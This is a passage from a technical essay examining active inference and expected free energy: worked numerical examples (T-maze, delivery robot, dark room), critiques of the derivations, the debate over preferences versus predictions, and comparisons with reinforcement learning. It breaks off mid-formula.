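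A policy in this loop is a fixed sequence of actions, so the robot cannot consider "look, then drive to whichever side flashed". It can only consider "look, then drive left" or "look, then drive right", and neither seems much better than guessing. The robot can plan again after looking, but the score for a fixed sequence doesn't account for that. Epistemic value partly compensates by rewarding the look itself. Other methods score branching plans, in which later actions depend on what the robot sees. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) report in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that such plans do better than fixed sequences when the results of actions are uncertain.

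### Cheese, shock and a cue

Wilson and colleagues use a maze simple enough to score by hand. An agent starts at a junction between two arms. One arm holds cheese and the other gives an electric shock, with even odds on which is which. An agent that enters an arm can never leave, and gets the same cheese or the same shock at every later step. It can also go down to a cue, an arrow that points to the cheese. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it cannot foresee using the arrow to get the cheese. (The original purpose of the example was to measure how much control the agent has over what it observes.)

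Wilson and colleagues specify a preference for cheese and an aversion to shocks but give no numbers, so the two example agents here use made-up ones. The shock-averse agent gives cheese a preferred probability of 0.5, shock 0.02, and each of the two arrows 0.24. At the cue it will see one of the arrows, so the preference cost is −ln 0.24 = 1.427 nats. It also learns from the arrow where the cheese is, which is worth 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. Subtracting this gives a score of 0.734. In an arm it expects cheese or shock with equal probability, so the average preference cost is ½(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.02) = 2.303. An arm yields no information in this model, so this is also its score.

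The shock-tolerant agent has preferences of 0.6 for cheese, 0.2 for shock and 0.1 for each arrow.

| | Shock-averse: cue | Shock-averse: either arm | Shock-tolerant: cue | Shock-tolerant: either arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.734 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0.367 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0.734 | 2.303 | 1.609 | 1.060 |
| Probability of the choice | 0.71 | 0.15 each | 0.22 | 0.39 each |

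Both agents prefer cheese to shock, would gain the same one bit of information from the cue, and correctly minimise expected free energy. Yet one usually checks the cue first, while the other usually guesses, and its first move leaves it stuck with the shock 39% of the time. Wilson and colleagues write that the cue is the best choice because information is valuable in itself, but whether it is the best choice depends on what else the agent prefers.

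The numbers for the arrows explain this, though someone inspecting the agent might well skip them. The shock-tolerant agent gives each arrow 0.1 and a shock 0.2, so it prefers getting a shock to seeing an arrow. No engineer would intend this, but preferences in this theory are a probability distribution, so the numbers have to add up to 1. An engineer who raises cheese to 0.6 and leaves shock at 0.2 has only 0.2 left for the arrows, and has no way to mark them as irrelevant. The software library pymdp eases the problem by splitting observations into separate channels, so that the engineer can give the arrows a flat distribution. But the agent at the cue then registers "no reward" in the reward channel, and someone has to choose a number for that.

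The choice of hidden states matters as much. An arm yields no information here because Wilson and colleagues' model has a single hidden state for being in an arm, which produces cheese or shock with equal probability. The hidden state could instead include the cheese's location, as it does in Da Costa and colleagues' model of their own T-maze. An agent that finds a shock on the left then learns that the cheese is on the right, even though it can no longer get there. With this change, each arm is also worth 1 bit. Although the maze and the preferences stay the same, the probability of going to the cue falls from 0.71 to 0.55 for the shock-averse agent and from 0.22 to 0.13 for the shock-tolerant one.

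Suppose the agents can plan several steps ahead and allow for what they will learn from the arrow. Over two steps, the shock-tolerant agent's plan to read the arrow and then take the cheese scores 2.120, the same as walking into an arm and staying there. Over three steps, the plan to read the arrow scores 2.631, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 3.180 for going straight to an arm. So an observer needs to know how far ahead the agent plans as well as what it prefers.

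Even a well-informed agent can choose a poor action if it draws its actions at random from the softmax. Once the shock-averse agent has seen an arrow pointing left, the left arm scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693, another look at the cue scores 1.427, and the right arm scores 3.912. The agent then takes the cheese with probability 0.66, goes back to look at the arrow with probability 0.32, and walks into the shock with probability of about 0.03. Engineers can make the worse choices less likely by multiplying every score by a constant before the softmax, but this adds another number for a person to find and understand. A factor of 4 raises the probability of taking the cheese to 0.95.

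### Free energy in the future

Averaging ordinary free energy over the observations that a plan is predicted to bring gives a quantity that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, call the free energy of the future. They found that this quantity differs from expected free energy. Expected free energy therefore does not follow from the argument that agents minimise free energy and, because they cannot know their future observations, must plan by minimising the free energy they expect.

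The two differ in one term. Write P̃(o, s) for the agent's model after the preferences have gone into it. Then

free energy of the future = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)],

expected free energy = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)].

The upper line contains the agent's belief after it has seen the observation, Q(s | o), and the lower line contains its belief beforehand, Q(s | π). The two lines differ by exactly the epistemic value. Replacing Q(s | o) with Q(s | π) introduces this information bonus, but averaging free energy over the future gives no reason to make that replacement.

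The direct extension can even discourage curiosity. Ordinary free energy includes a complexity term, which penalises changes in belief. Applying that penalty to future beliefs gives the agent a reason to avoid plans that would teach it something. The agent may become averse to information or merely indifferent to it, depending on how the preferences enter the model. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. In the T-maze as scored above, it only removes the cue's bonus, which lowers the shock-averse agent's probability of going to the cue from 0.71 to 0.55.

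*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) says that any real free energy of the future should measure the divergence between the agent's approximate beliefs and its model of future states, and should bound the surprise of future observations. Expected free energy does neither. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) also observes that the standard definition of expected free energy is not the expected value of variational free energy.

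Millidge and colleagues propose starting from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This divergence has an intuitive meaning and keeps an information term, which preserves curiosity. With exact inference, it equals the risk term without the ambiguity term. The shock-averse agent's scores then become 0.734 for the cue and 1.609 for an arm, and it goes to the cue with probability 0.55, so the choice of formula changes its behaviour.

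### The derivation from precise agents

Proponents now give another answer, which starts from physics and does not treat expected free energy as an ordinary average. The clearest version, by Da Costa and colleagues, describes a world in which external states s, observations o and actions a evolve together. An agent is "precise" if the full course of the external states determines everything it observes and does. They argue that people are precise agents because people are large enough for classical mechanics to apply, so a sufficiently detailed description of their surroundings would determine their behaviour.

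The proof is short. Let h be the agent's history so far. By the definition of conditional probability,

−ln P(a | h) = E[ln P(s, o | a, h) − ln P(s, o, a | h)],

where E is the average over what may happen if the agent does a. Expanding both logarithms gives four terms. Two of them concern how uncertain the observations are given the external states, and how uncertain the actions are given everything else. For a precise agent nothing is uncertain there, so both are zero and drop out. This leaves

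−ln P(a | h) = E[ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h)],

which has the form of expected free energy. The lower its expected free energy, the more probable a course of action is. Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s, o | a, h) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o | h) as its preferences.

Interpreting P(s, o | h) as the agent's preferences requires caution. It is the probability of what will happen, given the agent's history, before anyone knows what the agent will do. It averages the predictions for each possible action, weighted by how probable the action is. Under this interpretation, a gambler who loses money every Friday prefers to lose money on Fridays. The derivation doesn't settle whether an agent can expect one thing and want another, because it uses the same distribution for both.

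The other difficulty is ambiguity, which is the uncertainty of observations when the external states are known. The precise-agent assumption makes observations a function of external states, and the proof in the paper's appendix uses this. Ambiguity is therefore zero in every case the theorem covers. Da Costa and colleagues split the formula into risk and ambiguity and say that agents minimise both, which is only trivially true for ambiguity.

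Suppose that, given the delivery robot's history, its surroundings could develop in ten equally probable ways, and that the robot turns left in seven of them. Before the turn, each way has probability 1/10. Given a left turn, each of the seven has probability 1/7. The risk of turning left is the divergence between these distributions, ln(10/7) = 0.357 nats, and the ambiguity is zero. The formula then gives the probability of a left turn as e<sup>−0.357</sup> = 0.7, which is just the seven cases in ten assumed at the start. The result would be the same whether the robot was curious, reckless or choosing at random.

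The theorem doesn't apply to an agent's own model, which is much coarser than a complete description of its surroundings. Using the model brings ambiguity back, but the two terms that the proof drops are then no longer zero and need not cancel. Da Costa and colleagues warn against confusing an agent's representations with the external states. The T-maze agents aren't instances of the theorem either. In the theorem, the values of e<sup>−G</sup> for all possible courses of action are probabilities and add up to 1. For the shock-averse agent they are 0.48, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.68, so the softmax has to scale them up. The sum is below 1 because someone made up the agent's preferences instead of taking them from its own record.

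De Vries accepts precise agents and gives a reason to expect them. When small agents combine into a larger one, their fast fluctuations average out, and the larger agent responds almost deterministically to its sensors. This may well be true of large agents, but it does not restore the ambiguity term. If the agent's responses are deterministic and its sensors are noisy, the same algebra gives the divergence between predicted and "preferred" states and observations taken together, with no separate penalty for noisy observations.

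Proponents have conceded much of this. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, quotes a 2023 paper by Friston and others that derives expected free energy for systems with almost no random fluctuations. The 2023 paper calls ambiguity redundant as a description of such systems, but says that "in applications of the FEP, the ambiguity term is retained" so that the agent will seek out unambiguous situations. This is a good engineering reason, and it means that a designer adds the term because of what it makes the agent do.

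### Four formulas under one name

Champion and colleagues also find that the literature contains at least four expressions for expected free energy, which are not all equal. The first two, given earlier, are risk plus ambiguity and the negative of the sum of preference satisfaction and information. The third also adds risk to ambiguity, but measures risk by comparing predicted and preferred states instead of observations. The fourth, written in terms of entropy and expected energy, equals the third. When all four share the same likelihood table, the score based on states is never lower than the score based on observations, and is usually higher.

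They then ask which expression has a justification, and find an argument in the literature for the version with preferences over states. It assumes that the agent will at some point reach the states it prefers. They find no comparable argument for the version with preferences over observations, the one with the information bonus. Yet one can recover the other three expressions from that version, as equals or upper bounds, and only the entropy formula from the justified one.

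Whether the robot scores states or observations can change its behaviour. Suppose its charging light is right only 60 per cent of the time, and the engineer sets the preferred probability of being docked to 0.9. The matching preferred probability of seeing the light on is 0.58. One plan is certain to dock the robot, and another has an even chance. If the robot scores states, it picks the certain plan with probability 0.60. If it scores observations, that probability falls to 0.503, because such an unreliable light looks much the same under both plans.

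Some preferences over observations cannot be expressed as preferences over states. Champion and colleagues take a two-state sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time and ask for one reading to occur with probability 0.8. No mixture of states can produce that, because the reading occurs only 60 per cent of the time even if the system is always in the matching state. Solving for the preferred state probabilities gives 2 and −1. The same problem arises at the first step of the T-maze, where the model has one state that yields cheese or shock with equal probability and two that yield arrows, so no distribution over those states makes cheese more probable than shock.

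Champion and colleagues stress that a planner can work with preferences over either observations or states. The problem arises when someone applies a guarantee proved for one version to an agent that uses another. They favour states as mathematically safer, but acknowledge that when a neural network has learned the states, an engineer may be unable to say which ones to prefer.

### Planning as ordinary inference

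In the most recent attempt at a foundation, de Vries and collaborators have the agent plan by minimising ordinary variational free energy, just as it does in perception, rather than a special quantity for the future. The agent's model of the future is modified to make this work. Nuijten and colleagues multiply the agent's predictive model by a preference prior and several "epistemic priors". They prove that the free energy of the result equals the expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, up to a constant. The probability of each plan then comes from a softmax over its expected free energy, its complexity and any built-in habit.

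The complexity cost guards against what Nuijten and colleagues call optimistic inference. Planning by inference means assuming that the goal has been reached and working out which actions probably led there. An agent in the T-maze that assumes it has found cheese can therefore conclude that it walked into an arm and the cheese happened to be in it. The complexity cost penalises beliefs about the future that differ from what the model predicts, such as the belief that the left arm holds the cheese when the odds are even.

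One epistemic prior gives more weight to a plan the more widely spread the states it may lead to, and another gives more weight to states that produce clear observations. In the T-maze, going to the cue may lead to either of two states, so that plan's weight doubles. Going to the arm leads to a single state that produces either of two observations with equal probability, so that state's weight halves. These priors are unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference is meant to produce, whereas a prior is normally fixed before inference begins. They take this form because it makes the unwanted terms in the proof cancel.

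De Vries concludes that choosing policies by expected free energy introduces no new principle and follows from standard inference "under the modeling commitments described above". The mathematics is right, and the result is useful in practice because one algorithm can handle both perception and planning. But it does not answer Millidge and colleagues, because those commitments already include the curiosity. Nuijten and colleagues report from their own experiments that the epistemic priors are necessary and sufficient for the information-gathering behaviour. If an engineer leaves them out, the agent still plans by minimising variational free energy, but it no longer goes out of its way to read the arrow.

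## Wanting, expecting and intending

The delivery robot's preference of 0.95 for "charging" in table C and its belief that the charger is on the left are both probabilities, but new evidence should change only the belief. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* describes a goal in this theory as assigning more probability to some states than to others, which marks what the most probable state "should be" whatever the agent does.

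Active inference gives beliefs and goals the same form, and Byrnes objected to this in a December 2024 addition to *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*. People can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. A patient may hope for a clear scan but expect bad news. Byrnes considers this obvious, thinks it "deeply incompatible with the very foundation" of active inference, and has yet to see a proponent address it in a way that makes sense.

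To put the robot in the patient's position, suppose another machine occupies the only charger nine times out of ten. Driving there then gives the robot a 0.1 chance of charging, and staying put gives it none. Against table C, the risk of driving is 2.38 nats and the risk of staying is 3.00, so a softmax over the two gives driving a probability of 0.65. The robot therefore usually drives to the charger, even though its model gives failure a probability of 0.9. It can want one reading and expect another without contradiction, because the preference comes from table C and the expectation from tables A, B and D.

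### Whether a preference is still a prediction

Byrnes's objection does hold against an older version of the theory. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish two theories that the literature conflates as "predictive processing", the philosophers' term for accounts of the mind as a prediction machine. In the "optimistic" theory, the agent has only predictions. Some are favourable and very hard to revise, like the fixed priors of the early literature, and the agent acts to fulfil them. In the "preference" theory, which they date to the introduction of expected free energy in 2015, the agent estimates its present state and separately scores its policies against preferred outcomes.

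In *The lure of free energy*, the philosopher Schwarz objects to the optimistic theory that someone who reaches for a slice of pizza does not think the slice is already in their mouth. If they did, they would have trouble picking it up, since they need to know where the plate and their hand are. And if a false belief about eating pizza does cause the reaching, something has to explain why people's false beliefs are so regularly about things that are good for them. Junker and colleagues add a difficulty from the philosopher Colin Klein. The prediction "When I am thirsty, I drink water" has to persist despite contrary evidence, or a thirsty person could stop predicting it. But it must change at once when the person learns that the water is contaminated. Exceptions could be added for contamination, religious fasts, hunger strikes and so on, but the prediction would become a long list of everything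 the person might do, whereas a person with desires only has to want the contaminated water less.

Separating beliefs from preferences solves both problems, but Junker and colleagues argue that it gives up much of the appeal of predictive processing, which lay in the promise to explain the whole mind with one kind of state. A theory that includes preferences is "Humean", after David Hume, in that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. Proponents of predictive processing can therefore keep to one kind of state or try to explain all of agency, but not both.

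Proponents of active inference disagree about whether it removes the distinction between wanting and expecting. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, write that there is "no essential difference" between goals and beliefs. On their account, an agent acts on the expectations it holds firmly and revises those it holds less firmly, and how firmly it holds an expectation can change. For example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics, and then does badly, may turn that goal into a more modest belief about herself. Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* likewise calls goals "just beliefs about the future". Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, take the other side. They distinguish models of motor control from models of decisions, and argue that the theory can lack a mathematical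 term called "desire" without contradicting the everyday psychology of beliefs and desires.

One way to decide is to check whether contrary evidence changes the number. If the robot sat with a flat battery for a year, its forecast of the next reading would move towards "not charging". Table C would still hold 0.95, and the robot never uses it to forecast anything, so it is a prediction only in notation. But this depends on the design. Suppose the robot learned table C by counting the outcomes it met, starting with 19 counts for "charging" and one for "not charging". After a hundred readings of "not charging", the preferred probability of charging would be 19/120, or about 0.16. Table C would then be a real prediction, but few people would want this design, because the robot would have come to prefer a flat battery.

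Keeping separate tables for beliefs and preferences is less parsimonious, but it lets an inspector distinguish an agent's goals from its beliefs. An inspector who finds "charging: 0.95" in an optimistic agent can't tell whether the agent thinks it is charging or wants to be.

### The dark room

A dark, silent room offers almost perfectly predictable sensations, so an agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should apparently find one and stay there. People and other animals do not behave this way, and hunger, the obvious explanation, is not enough by itself to explain why. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote Klein's point that a person lying still could predict the course of their hunger perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

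In 2012, Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the dark-room problem in a dialogue between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on a model. The variability of the sensations, written H(s), is lowest in a dark room, but the free energy principle concerns H(s | m), the average surprise of the sensations to an agent with model m.

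Suppose an animal can stay in a dark room or go out to a street with four equally common sights. If its model gives each sight a probability of 0.24 and darkness 0.04, its average surprise is 1.43 nats in the street and 3.22 in the room, so it leaves the room, even though nothing there ever changes. If its model instead gives darkness 0.96 and each sight 0.01, its average surprise is 0.04 nats in the room and 4.61 in the street, so it stays. Friston points out that such animals exist and live in caves.

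Thornton suspects that this is circular, because surprise reduction was supposed to explain adaptive behaviour but does so only if agents already have the right model. Without a suitable model, the hypothesis implies that every agent would seek out the dark room. If the model can be chosen freely, the hypothesis becomes true by definition. Friston says the tautology is deliberate: "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist." He compares it to natural selection, in which organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Clark, the philosopher, admires the theory's unity but finds it "a little bit too accommodating", since it is compatible with a vast range of minds and ways of life.

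Sun and Firestone made this complaint more precise in 2020 by comparing the explanation to one given by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Asked why people talk to themselves when nobody rewards them for it, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think the same is true of the claim that "people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will". One could just as easily explain dancing by saying that people predict they will not stand still.

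Two groups of proponents answered them. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argued that an agent that minimises expected free energy will explore, because what it learns outside reduces its errors in the long term. Van de Cruys and colleagues argued that creatures optimistically predict adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and that this drives them out to look for food.

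In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply that the appeal to optimism tacitly reintroduces desires, because a prediction counts as optimistic only relative to what someone wants. An ascetic's optimistic forecast is a day of solitary meditation, while somebody else's is a feast. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature right. This room should be paradise for an agent that predicts only a healthy body. They argue that curiosity does not explain why people replay a favourite song, or why a terminally ill patient takes the trip they always meant to take. Seth and colleagues also did not specify the period over which minds minimise their errors.

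Their best argument is that people sometimes predict a bad outcome and act to prevent it. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions were self-fulfilling, that forecast should make them drink more, and anyone who forecasts a stock-market crash should try to cause one. This is a serious problem for the optimistic theory. An agent whose preferences are separate from its predictions easily avoids this problem, because it can predict a bad evening under one policy and choose another. But then wanting to stay sober explains the choice, as it does in ordinary psychology.

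The preferences supplied therefore explain most of where an agent ends up. In the calculation above, both animals had the same room, street and formula, and different model probabilities reversed the behaviour. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a paper by proponents, makes the compatible point that what counts as the minimum of free energy depends on whether one gives the agent preferences. Without them, the minimum is an accurate picture of the world. The theory contributes more to explaining *how* an agent gets what it prefers, for instance when it should stop to gather information. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, allows that the free energy principle might avoid the dark room, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world.

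The principle does not supply good preferences either. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, argue that a fish should avoid being out of water because that state is surprising for a fish. The argument works in this case, but Schwarz points out that what is typical and what is desirable often differ. Most of an insect's thousands of offspring die very young without trying to, and animals seek out mating even when it is extremely rare in their lives.

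### Reactive, "sentient" and intentional

If a thermostat, a beetle and a person all act to bring about expected states, a theory of purpose needs a way to distinguish them. In 2023, Friston and colleagues proposed dividing behaviour into three kinds.

| Kind | How the agent selects an action | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It responds to the present situation without anticipating what its action will lead to | Thermostats; a program that looks up the best action in a table |
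| "Sentient" | It ranks policies by expected free energy, using a model of what it will observe after acting | Perhaps insects |
| Intentional | It does the same, and also rules out moves that lead away from a particular hidden state it intends to reach | Perhaps mammals |

Friston and colleagues define sentient behaviour as "the capacity to generate appropriate responses to sensory perturbations". It differs from reactive behaviour because it uses a model that includes the consequences of acting. By their definition, the delivery robot is sentient if it compares the readings it would get from turning left and turning right. "Sentient" here does not have its usual meaning of able to feel, and they leave open whether subjective experience could have a similar explanation.

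This division answers part of Byrnes's complaint about thermostats, since it separates a machine that merely holds a set point from one that considers its future. The definition of intentional behaviour, at the top of the scale, is less satisfactory. Friston and colleagues write that a baby, or an "unexplainable neural network", could not by definition act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states and any means of specifying intended ones. But an opaque network that reliably steered towards some end would worry its overseers just as much, whether or not its behaviour counted as intentional. The definition covers one way of pursuing a goal, so it would be a mistake to use it to test whether an AI system has any goals.

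### Planning backward

Intentional behaviour adds a method that Friston and colleagues call inductive planning. It adapts backward induction, which mathematicians have used since the 1950s to solve problems by working from the end to the beginning. Suppose the robot is in room A. Doors connect A to rooms B and C, B to room D, and D to the charging bay. Room C has no other exit. The robot proceeds as follows.

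1. It marks the charging bay as the intended state.
2. It turns its transition table into a map of yes and no. A move counts as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold.
3. It finds every room from which it could reach the bay in one move, which gives D. Then it finds the rooms that lead to D, which gives B, and then those that lead to B, which gives A. It stops there, because A is where it is now. The bay is three moves away.
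4. It goes back one stage, to the rooms at most two moves from the bay. Room B is among them. Room C is not, since from C the robot would have to return through A, for a total of four moves.
5. It adds a large penalty to the expected free energy of any policy that leads to a room outside that set, chooses a policy in the usual way, moves, and repeats the procedure.

The robot therefore goes to B, although it has scored only the next move. This takes much less computation than going through every sequence of moves, because the backward pass only has to update a list of rooms. The intended state is a hidden state, not an observation, so the robot has to know both its current state and its target state.

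The simplification in the second step treats each change as either possible or impossible, so a door that opens one time in ten counts as much as one that always opens, provided the threshold is below a tenth. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of how the world changes. In a corridor full of people, the shortest route the method finds may be a poor one.

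### Neurons and programs that play Pong

The three kinds of behaviour came from an argument about the DishBrain experiment, in which Kagan and colleagues connected human or rodent neurons to a game of Pong. Some electrodes stimulated the cells according to the positions of the ball and paddle, and others recorded the activity that moved the paddle. When the paddle missed, the cells received either unpredictable noise or no stimulation. Short rallies appeared after a few minutes.

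The paper's title described the neurons as sentient, and Fuat Balci and others objected in a letter to the same journal in 2023. Other readers were unimpressed because neural networks on computers had learned Pong years earlier. Friston and colleagues wrote their definitions partly in reply, and Kagan and Friston worked on both the experiment and the defence. The definitions remove the claim that the cells feel anything, which leaves a much less startling claim than most people would take from the word "sentience".

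They simulated the game to show that avoiding unpredictability could be enough to produce the rallies. The ball bounced at 45 degrees in a box 5 units wide and 6 high, and the program received 30 pixels that were either on or off. It started with no information about what any of its 40 internal states looked like, or about its control of the paddle. They gave it no preference for hitting the ball, but whenever it missed, all the pixels became random.

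The program missed every ball for the first 150 time steps of a 512-step game, which represented about two minutes of play. It then began to produce rallies of one to seven hits. By then it had learned that some states are followed by noise. Those states have high ambiguity and therefore high expected free energy, so it moved the paddle to avoid them. An observer would say that the program was trying to hit the ball, but in its own model it was only avoiding noise.

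In a box 8 units wide and 4 high, the ball travels further sideways and comes back sooner. The program took about twice as long to learn this version and never managed more than four hits in a row, because it detected a likely miss only when it was imminent. Friston and colleagues then marked the states in which the paddle meets the ball as intended states and switched on backward planning. Rallies of four to six appeared after about a minute, and after three minutes the program played fluently. The neuron cultures never played like that, so Friston and colleagues suggest that their behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

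The simulation shows that avoiding ambiguity *can* produce short rallies, but it is weak evidence that the neurons produced theirs this way, since many learning rules would also produce short rallies. In the wide-box comparison, the improved program had a goal its predecessor lacked and could also look further ahead, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

In another simulation, an agent learned a maze of 100 squares while seeing only whether the square under it was white or black. With no target, it explored for 256 steps and did not return to a square until it had seen them all. Friston and colleagues then gave it a target and a dislike of black squares. When it preferred white to black by a factor of about 2.7, it took a short cut across a black square. When the factor was about 55, the planner excluded black squares, and the agent took a route of about 20 steps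 that avoided them. The strength of the preference thus determined whether the prohibition was absolute or could be outweighed by a shorter route.

The Tower of Hanoi test gives the cleanest comparison because both agents had a target. The puzzle had four coloured balls on three pillars, with 360 possible arrangements. Both agents had already learned how the moves work, and both were given the same 100 problems, with 12 moves for each problem. One agent had preferences over what the finished arrangement looks like, while the other had the arrangement itself as an intended state and could plan backward from it. The first agent solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer, because it looked one move ahead and a correct move can make the pillars look less like the target. The backward planner solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more. This is strong evidence that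 searching backward works on a small puzzle with known rules, a result that anyone familiar with planning would expect.

### Whether reinforcement learning could explain the same results

Besides claiming that their agents perform well, Friston and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. They argue that nobody can reward a culture of neurons, because nobody knows what it finds rewarding, whereas the free energy principle identifies unpredictability as aversive to it.

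This does not rule out the rival explanation from reinforcement learning. If unpredictable stimulation acts as a punishment, reinforcement learning also predicts that the cells will miss less often. The same applies to the simulated game. Friston and colleagues correctly say that they never rewarded the program, but a program that lost a point for every burst of static, and planned with a learned model, would have the same reason to move the paddle.

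The claim is more plausible for what Friston and colleagues call model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which action brings the most reward in each situation without learning what the action leads to. Their definition of reactive behaviour refers to this kind. Other reinforcement learning agents do learn a model and use it to simulate possible futures, as the researchers acknowledge near the end of the paper. If such an agent loses one point for each move until the balls match the target, standard dynamic programming will find a shortest solution. Friston and colleagues say of intentional Pong that "no reward or cost is being optimised", but they describe the method as assigning a "high cost" to ineligible states and adding it to the score of each policy.

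These simulations support the claim that an agent can learn to play a simple game from the structure of its observations, without anyone scoring its moves. They could not show that a reinforcement learning agent would fail, because none of them included one.

### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Friston and colleagues changed the kind of goal and the planning method together. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (December 2025) kept the same planner and varied only the preferences. Its agents had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right, without knowing at first where their moves would take them. Of the 256 possible policies, 6 led to the goal. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" preferences spread it out, with more on squares nearer the goal. Preferences could also be "shaped" to mark out a route, with a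 different target at each step. Ten agents of each kind made 200 attempts.

All ten agents with hard, shaped preferences succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Those with soft, shaped preferences took until about the 17th and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, both groups' success rates rose, collapsed at around the 50th attempt, and then recovered, with at least 60 per cent of the agents succeeding in most attempts. Agents with soft preferences did slightly better here, spending 15 per cent of the time on the goal square, against 14.2 per cent for those with hard preferences. The maximum possible was 20 per cent.

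An example with made-up numbers shows why the collapse happens. Suppose the preferred probability is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight squares. An agent that knows a correct route predicts three steps on unwanted squares and a fourth on the goal. The risk is 4.61 nats for each of the first three steps and 0.08 for the last, or 13.9 in total. If the agent knows nothing about a policy, it gives all nine squares equal probability at every step, and the risk is only 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total. The unknown policy looks much better than the correct one because a vague prediction is closer to a sharp preference than a sharp prediction of the wrong square is. With shaping, every step of the known route matches its own target, and its total risk falls to 0.3.

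A low risk score can therefore mean that a policy is good or that the agent does not know where it leads. The study found that another part of the calculation limited this problem by penalising unfamiliar policies. The usual pooling of policies before each action also helped, because it made it harder for a single bad policy to determine what the agent did. By trying unfamiliar policies, the agents also learned where they led, which amounts to a form of curiosity that was not designed in.

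The shaped agents did best because someone who already knew the way had written it into their preferences. They kept to one route, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six and learned more about how the grid worked. The study suggests that this broader knowledge might help the unshaped agents if a path were blocked, but did not test this. It also notes that soft and hard preferences correspond to frequent and rare rewards in reinforcement learning, and that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function.

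## What active inference adds to reward maximisation

If choosing an agent's preferences amounts to designing a reward function, proponents can't argue that active inference is safer because it does away with rewards. Some, such as Da Costa and colleagues, treat the overlap as a strength, arguing that active inference is general enough to include reinforcement learning. Their argument leaves open what an engineer would gain in safety or performance by switching to active inference.

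### A description that fits every agent

Any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies the following three assumptions is "behaviourally equivalent to an active inference agent" with some implicit model of the world and preferences.

1. The agent and its environment evolve together as a random process, so every course of events has a probability.
2. The agent is precise, so events outside it fully determine what it observes and does.
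3. The possible courses of events are countable, as they are with finitely many states and time steps. Da Costa and colleagues expect that further work could remove this condition.

Software meets these conditions almost automatically, because a digital computer has a finite memory and a clock, and an observer can treat any random numbers it draws as part of its environment. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because "behaviourally equivalent" means only that the two agents take the same actions with the same probabilities. "Implicit" means that an observer can attribute the model and the preferences to the agent, even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to them.

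This creates a dilemma for anyone relying on the principle for safety. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot with a reward for speed, and the robot learns to shove people aside. It satisfies the assumptions, so it is behaviourally equivalent to an active inference agent whose implicit preferences favour outcomes in which people get shoved. If every agent qualifies, knowing that a robot qualifies doesn't help its owner predict what it will do. An engineer can avoid this by reserving the name for robots with written tables, but then any assurance comes from the tables' contents, not from the universality result.

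Da Costa and colleagues answer that a shared form makes agents comparable. In active inference, they write, "all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences in world model". They suggest using the framework to uncover what other theories of agency assume. This is an advantage for two robots with written tables, because an inspector can compare their C tables and see that one robot prefers charging and the other prefers to be near the loading dock. If the robots instead ran neural networks trained on different rewards, the inspector would have two long lists of weights to compare.

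The advantage mostly disappears when somebody has to infer the tables from behaviour. Suppose an observer sees a robot turn left 70 times in 100 and assumes that it chooses by a softmax. The robot may want to charge, with the usual preference of 0.95, and believe with probability 0.64 that the charger is on the left. Or it may not care about charging and have a preferred probability of 0.7 for being in the left bay. Both explanations fit the record perfectly. The observer can distinguish them only if somebody moves the charger to the right in plain view. A robot that wants to charge would then turn left about 5 times in 100, while one that prefers the left bay would still do so 70 times. For an opaque agent, then, the framework provides a format for writing down beliefs and preferences but doesn't show which ones the agent has.

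### Rewards as log probabilities

A reward can be converted into a preference by making C(o) proportional to e<sup>r(o)</sup>, where r(o) is the reward for observation o. For example, a reward of one point for charging and zero for not charging gives preferred probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Conversely, the robot's preferred probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 correspond to a reward difference of 2.94 points.

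Reinforcement learning researchers have their own way of treating choice as inference, which they call control as inference. The engineer keeps the reward and adds to the agent's model a yes-or-no variable for whether each step went optimally, with the probability of "yes" proportional to e<sup>r</sup>. The agent assumes that the answer is "yes" at every step and infers which actions would probably have led there. If it does this approximately, while leaving its model of how the world responds unchanged, it ends up maximising

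Σ E[r(s, a)] + H[Q(a | s)],

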